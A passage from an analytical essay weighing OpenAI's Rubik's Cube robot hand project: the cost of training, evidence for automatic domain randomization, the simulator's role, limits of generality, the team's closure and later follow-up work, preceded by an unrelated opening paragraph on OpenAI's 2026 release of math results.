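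OpenAI changed its method of release again in October 2026, when it published hundreds of results at once. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on advice from an independent group of mathematicians about how to release them, and it set up a procedure for revising the papers. This time it was possible to calculate a success rate, and in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted full or partial results for 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted, or about 9%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A person still has to make that check, because a computer can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means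 what the announcement says.

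## Whether the method justified its cost and led to general-purpose hands

OpenAI wanted the cube to demonstrate a training method that could also work for other tasks. For 60 years engineers had built a custom machine for each hard task, because a human-like hand has too many joints to program directly. A neural network can learn to control one with enough simulated practice. OpenAI expected ADR to replace manual tuning, so that more computing power would allow more varied practice. In the blog post, Akkaya and colleagues wrote that ADR "removes the need for domain knowledge" and makes it simpler to apply their methods to new tasks.

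The work on the cube would make the next task easier if the method carried over to other objects, but if each new object needs its own simulator, instruments and months of training, OpenAI would have to do a similar amount of work every time.

### The cost of training

The control network trained for several months on 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs, which updated the network, and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, which ran the simulations. A month at that scale takes about 47,000 GPU-hours and 21 million core-hours. The network accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with 40,000 years for OpenAI Five, the company's system for playing the video game Dota 2, which used the same training software. The vision network needed much less computing, about three days on 24 GPUs.

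Akkaya and colleagues reported the hardware they used but not its price or electricity use. At an assumed 300 watts per GPU and 150 to 300 watts per worker machine, the cluster would have used about 115 to 215 megawatt-hours a month, excluding cooling.

OpenAI could not have gathered this much practice on real hands. Fitting 13,000 years of practice into one year would take 13,000 hands running day and night, and they would soon break. OpenAI's Peter Welinder told the podcast Gradient Dissent that an untrained network pushes every motor to full speed in different directions. The Shadow hand's makers, who ran it for five minutes at a time, were horrified to see OpenAI run it all day.

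Dexterous hands could also be trained without simulation. Liang and Kurenkov pointed to four researchers at Google Brain who, weeks earlier, had shown a real hand learning complex tasks in a few hours. Their software learned to predict the effects of the hand's movements, so it needed far less practice. Akkaya and colleagues cited similar work, in which a Shadow hand manipulated two Baoding balls (balls that people roll in their palms), but argued that learning directly on a robot limits the data and therefore works only for simple control strategies. Liang and Kurenkov accepted that Google's tasks might be easier than the cube. Google's result therefore casts doubt on whether months of simulation are the best general route, but it does not show that a hand could learn to manipulate the cube in hours.

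### What automatic randomization added

The best evidence about ADR comes from two pairs of networks, one pair for a solid block and one for the cube. All four trained for two weeks at a quarter of OpenAI's usual scale. In each pair, one network trained in simulations with randomization ranges that engineers had set by hand, and the other used ADR. The table compares these four with two networks that trained for much longer. Each average comes from ten trials on the real hand, each capped at 50 goals. The cube trials used the Giiker cube's sensors.

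| Training | Block: mean goals | Cube: mean goals | Cube: half the scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0% |
| ADR, long run ("XL") | 16.0 | 17.8 | 30% |
| ADR, best long run ("XXL") | 32.0 | 26.8 | 60% |

At equal compute, ADR reached about five times as many goals with the block and twice as many with the cube. The difference is 2.8 standard errors for the block, which is unlikely to be chance, and 1.9 for the cube, which is borderline. Neither network, each trained for two weeks, came close to completing half the scramble. In its best trials with the cube, the ADR network reached eight of the 43 goals.

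Only the months-long runs got further, and all of them used ADR. OpenAI did not give hand-set ranges the same amount of training, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from ADR and how much from extra compute. The block results suggest that longer training alone would not have been enough. The network with hand-set ranges had already learned the simulated task well, averaging 42.5 goals out of 50, but it averaged only 2.7 on the real hand.

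The hand-set ranges were also a weak baseline. Engineers had chosen them for the block in 2018, and the team reused them for the cube without retuning them, although it had since changed the hand and the simulator. In 2018, when the ranges suited the equipment, the block network averaged 18.8 goals, more than the 13.3 that ADR achieved in two weeks. ADR's clearest advantage was therefore that it saved labour, since the 2018 result had taken months of manual tuning.

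The team also tested the 2018 network on the modified hand, where its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Akkaya and colleagues presumed that changes to the equipment and the simulation were responsible. A network whose performance drops this much after changes to the hand is a poor basis for general-purpose robots, and ADR was meant to solve this kind of problem.

The team said in the blog post that ADR's performance on the real hand "eventually doubles over the baseline". The measured increase, from 18.8 to 32.0, was 70%, or about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be partly luck. The newer network was also larger and was trained in a better simulator, so the increase cannot all be credited to ADR.

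Akkaya and colleagues attributed the improvement to more varied training. They measured variety as the average logarithm of the width of each range:

H = (1/d) × Σ ln(upperᵢ − lowerᵢ)

Here d is the number of randomized properties, and an increase of x in H means the ranges are wider by a factor of eˣ on average. For the cube, H rose from −0.084 in the two-week ADR run to 0.467 in the XL run, which makes the ranges about 73% wider. The hand also reached many more goals, which fits the explanation. But in the XXL run H rose only to 0.479, making the ranges about 1% wider, while the average number of goals reached rose from 17.8 to 26.8. Variety can hardly explain that last improvement, which may come from other changes during training or from chance.

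The evidence for randomization is much stronger than the evidence for automating it. A vision network trained without any randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. Hand-set randomization reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees, and ADR reduced it to 7.5.

### How much the simulator mattered

Irpan thought people gave randomization too much credit. He pointed to a test in the paper's appendix, in which a more accurate simulation of the hand raised the average number of face rotations from 4.8 to 14.3. This seemed to him "a pivotal jump", and he concluded that the project's progress came mostly from learning how to set up a Rubik's Cube simulator.

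The figures are correct, but they come from a simplified cube on which only two faces could turn. OpenAI ran ten trials with each simulation. The gap is large compared with the spread of the results, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers had added simulated tendons and pulleys so the finger joints bent together as they do on the real hand, then adjusted the simulation until its joint movements matched recorded ones.

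The team made these improvements to the model of the hand. It had calibrated the cube only roughly, although it did have to bevel the edges of the simulated pieces to stop them from jamming. A better model of the hand can be reused with other objects, so this work was less specific to the cube than Irpan suggested. His broader point still holds, because a more accurate model of the hand tripled performance in OpenAI's own test, even though its blog post said that ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world".

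Irpan pointed out that if a simulator leaves out magnetism, no amount of randomizing friction or mass will teach a network how two magnets move. Randomization helps with quantities that engineers have modelled but do not know precisely. He said it trades some of an engineer's design time for GPU time, at a rate that depends on the task. He thought it worked best for vision, where varied lighting and textures are easy to simulate, while most interesting problems in handling objects depend on contact forces, which are very hard to model.

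### One hand and one object

The most common objection to the claim of generality, made in the item *Cube Controversy*, was that the robot had trained for "virtual millennia" and could do nothing except manipulate the puzzle. Even manipulating the block required a separately trained network. The method was arguably more general than any one network, because OpenAI had used it for both objects and for vision as well as control.

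OpenAI's best reply was that the network could adapt. The team had not scored the trials with the glove and the tied fingers, but it measured adaptation in simulation. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through a trial, the network failed much more often at first and then improved, but it never fully regained its normal performance. They could also tell from the network's memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether a simulated cube was larger or smaller than average, although they had not trained the network to record this.

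Akkaya and colleagues called this meta-learning, or learning to learn. They defined the term narrowly, as learning about the physics of the surroundings, because each network had only one task. The results are good evidence that the hand could cope with a worn joint or a slightly larger cube, but not that it could learn a new task such as opening a bottle.

Liang and Kurenkov listed the human work that went into this single task, including the rebuilt cube, the cage, the simulation and the rewards. The paper had 18 authors, far more than most robotics papers, and they took over a year to extend the block project to the cube. Many purpose-built machines solved the cube nearly every time without months of training, and one took 0.38 seconds. Liang and Kurenkov said that OpenAI's "general" approach arguably still cost more for each new task than programming a special robot.

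OpenAI could answer that the fast machines can do nothing else. That is a good reason to study human-like hands, but it still matters how much engineering and computing each new skill takes. The only direct evidence of this is the step from block to cube, which is hard to interpret because the cube was a much harder object and the team spent part of the time on tools it could reuse. One of these tools copied a trained network's skill into a network of a different design, which avoided restarting months of training. Irpan liked this more than ADR. A fairer test would have been to give the same hand a third object and record how much engineering and computing the new task needed.

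### Why OpenAI closed the robotics team

OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, a year after the announcement. The closure became public in 2021, when Zaremba mentioned it in *What could make AI conscious?*, an interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast. According to *Bye Bye Bots*, a company representative told VentureBeat that OpenAI expected to make more progress towards AGI with other approaches, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

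Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. The hand had 13,000 years of simulated practice, but robotics had no collection of data comparable to the text available for training language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, first learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of existing text, a stage called pre-training, and could then attempt many tasks immediately. Zaremba said that when OpenAI started the robotics team, it thought it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". By 2021 he believed that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points". He also thought that powerful video models might help robots, but that they would need far more computing power than text models and would be hard to run in real time.

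Zaremba, who had led the project and had reason to judge it kindly, did not regard it as a failure. He told Gradient Dissent that he still believed "quite strongly" in the team's approach and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. But his advice for a new robotics company was very different from what his team had done. He would hire many people, collect a million trajectories, or recorded movements, and train a model on them with supervised learning, which learns from examples instead of trial and error. OpenAI's hand had learned without any recorded demonstrations. His advice therefore undermines OpenAI's original claim more than the closure does, since the closure could have been just a change of priorities.

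Irpan had raised a similar doubt in 2019. He thought even a few real examples could be very useful, and that ignoring them during training seemed a waste. He saw two possible futures for robot learning, one in which huge amounts of computing power and rich simulators would be enough, and another in which simulation would never be more than a first step before training on real data.

### Whether the work "went nowhere"

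In November 2023, Gary Marcus cited the hand when warning about rumours of another OpenAI breakthrough, known as Q*. He recalled doubting that the skill would carry over from the laboratory to the outside world. "It went nowhere," Marcus wrote, adding that OpenAI had quietly closed the robotics division a year or two later.

He was right that the hand did not become the general-purpose robot OpenAI had hoped for, but "nowhere" is too strong a verdict on the research. Other researchers took up ADR, including a team at the chip company Nvidia. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire, Makoviychuk et al., 2022) adapted it to run across many simulations at once in Isaac Gym, Nvidia's simulator, and transferred the resulting skill to a real Allegro hand, which has four fingers and 16 joints. ADR could therefore work with a different hand, simulator and team. But the hand only had to turn a solid cube to one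 random orientation after another, with no faces to rotate and no solution to plan. This was close to what OpenAI's hand had done in 2018, so the project supports the method but doesn't show that it extends to objects that are harder to manipulate.

ADR was still in use in October 2026. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) used it to train simulated hands on the same cube-turning task, with 2 billion frames of training for each version. OpenAI's 13,000 years of training, at 12.5 decisions a second, come to about 5 trillion decisions, some 2,500 times as many. The comparison is very rough, because a frame may not match a decision and a solid cube is much easier to handle than a Rubik's Cube, but research with ADR clearly no longer requires training on OpenAI's scale. The new method also used knowledge of human hand postures to guide the search for useful movements, a kind of human guidance OpenAI had hoped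 to do without. It reached more goals in a row than the alternatives that lacked this knowledge.

OpenAI began recruiting for a new robotics team in early 2025, but its return to the field is not evidence that the 2019 method was the right one.

Later that year the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, argued that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because human hands depend on a rich sense of touch that video does not record. OpenAI's hand is a partial counterexample, since its control network completed some scrambles without touch data. But it relied on motion capture and, for the scrambles it completed in the test, on the Giiker cube's sensors, neither of which a robot in a kitchen would have. The hand's record is thus compatible with Brooks's view that touch matters, although OpenAI never tested whether touch sensors would have helped.

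Newer companies are trying to collect the human data that Zaremba's team lacked. Genesis AI trains its wheeled robot, Eno, with sensor gloves that cost $300 (Popa, 2026, *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*). The company still uses simulation. It designs the glove, human-sized robot hands, a general model called GENE-26.5 and its own simulator together to narrow the gap between simulation and reality (Voss, 2026, *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*). In November 2026 investors put $500 million into the company at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The investment shows that they expect such hands to become useful, but it is not evidence of how reliably the hands work. Voss still uses plugging in a cable, which takes a person about two seconds, as an example of how much a robot has to get right.
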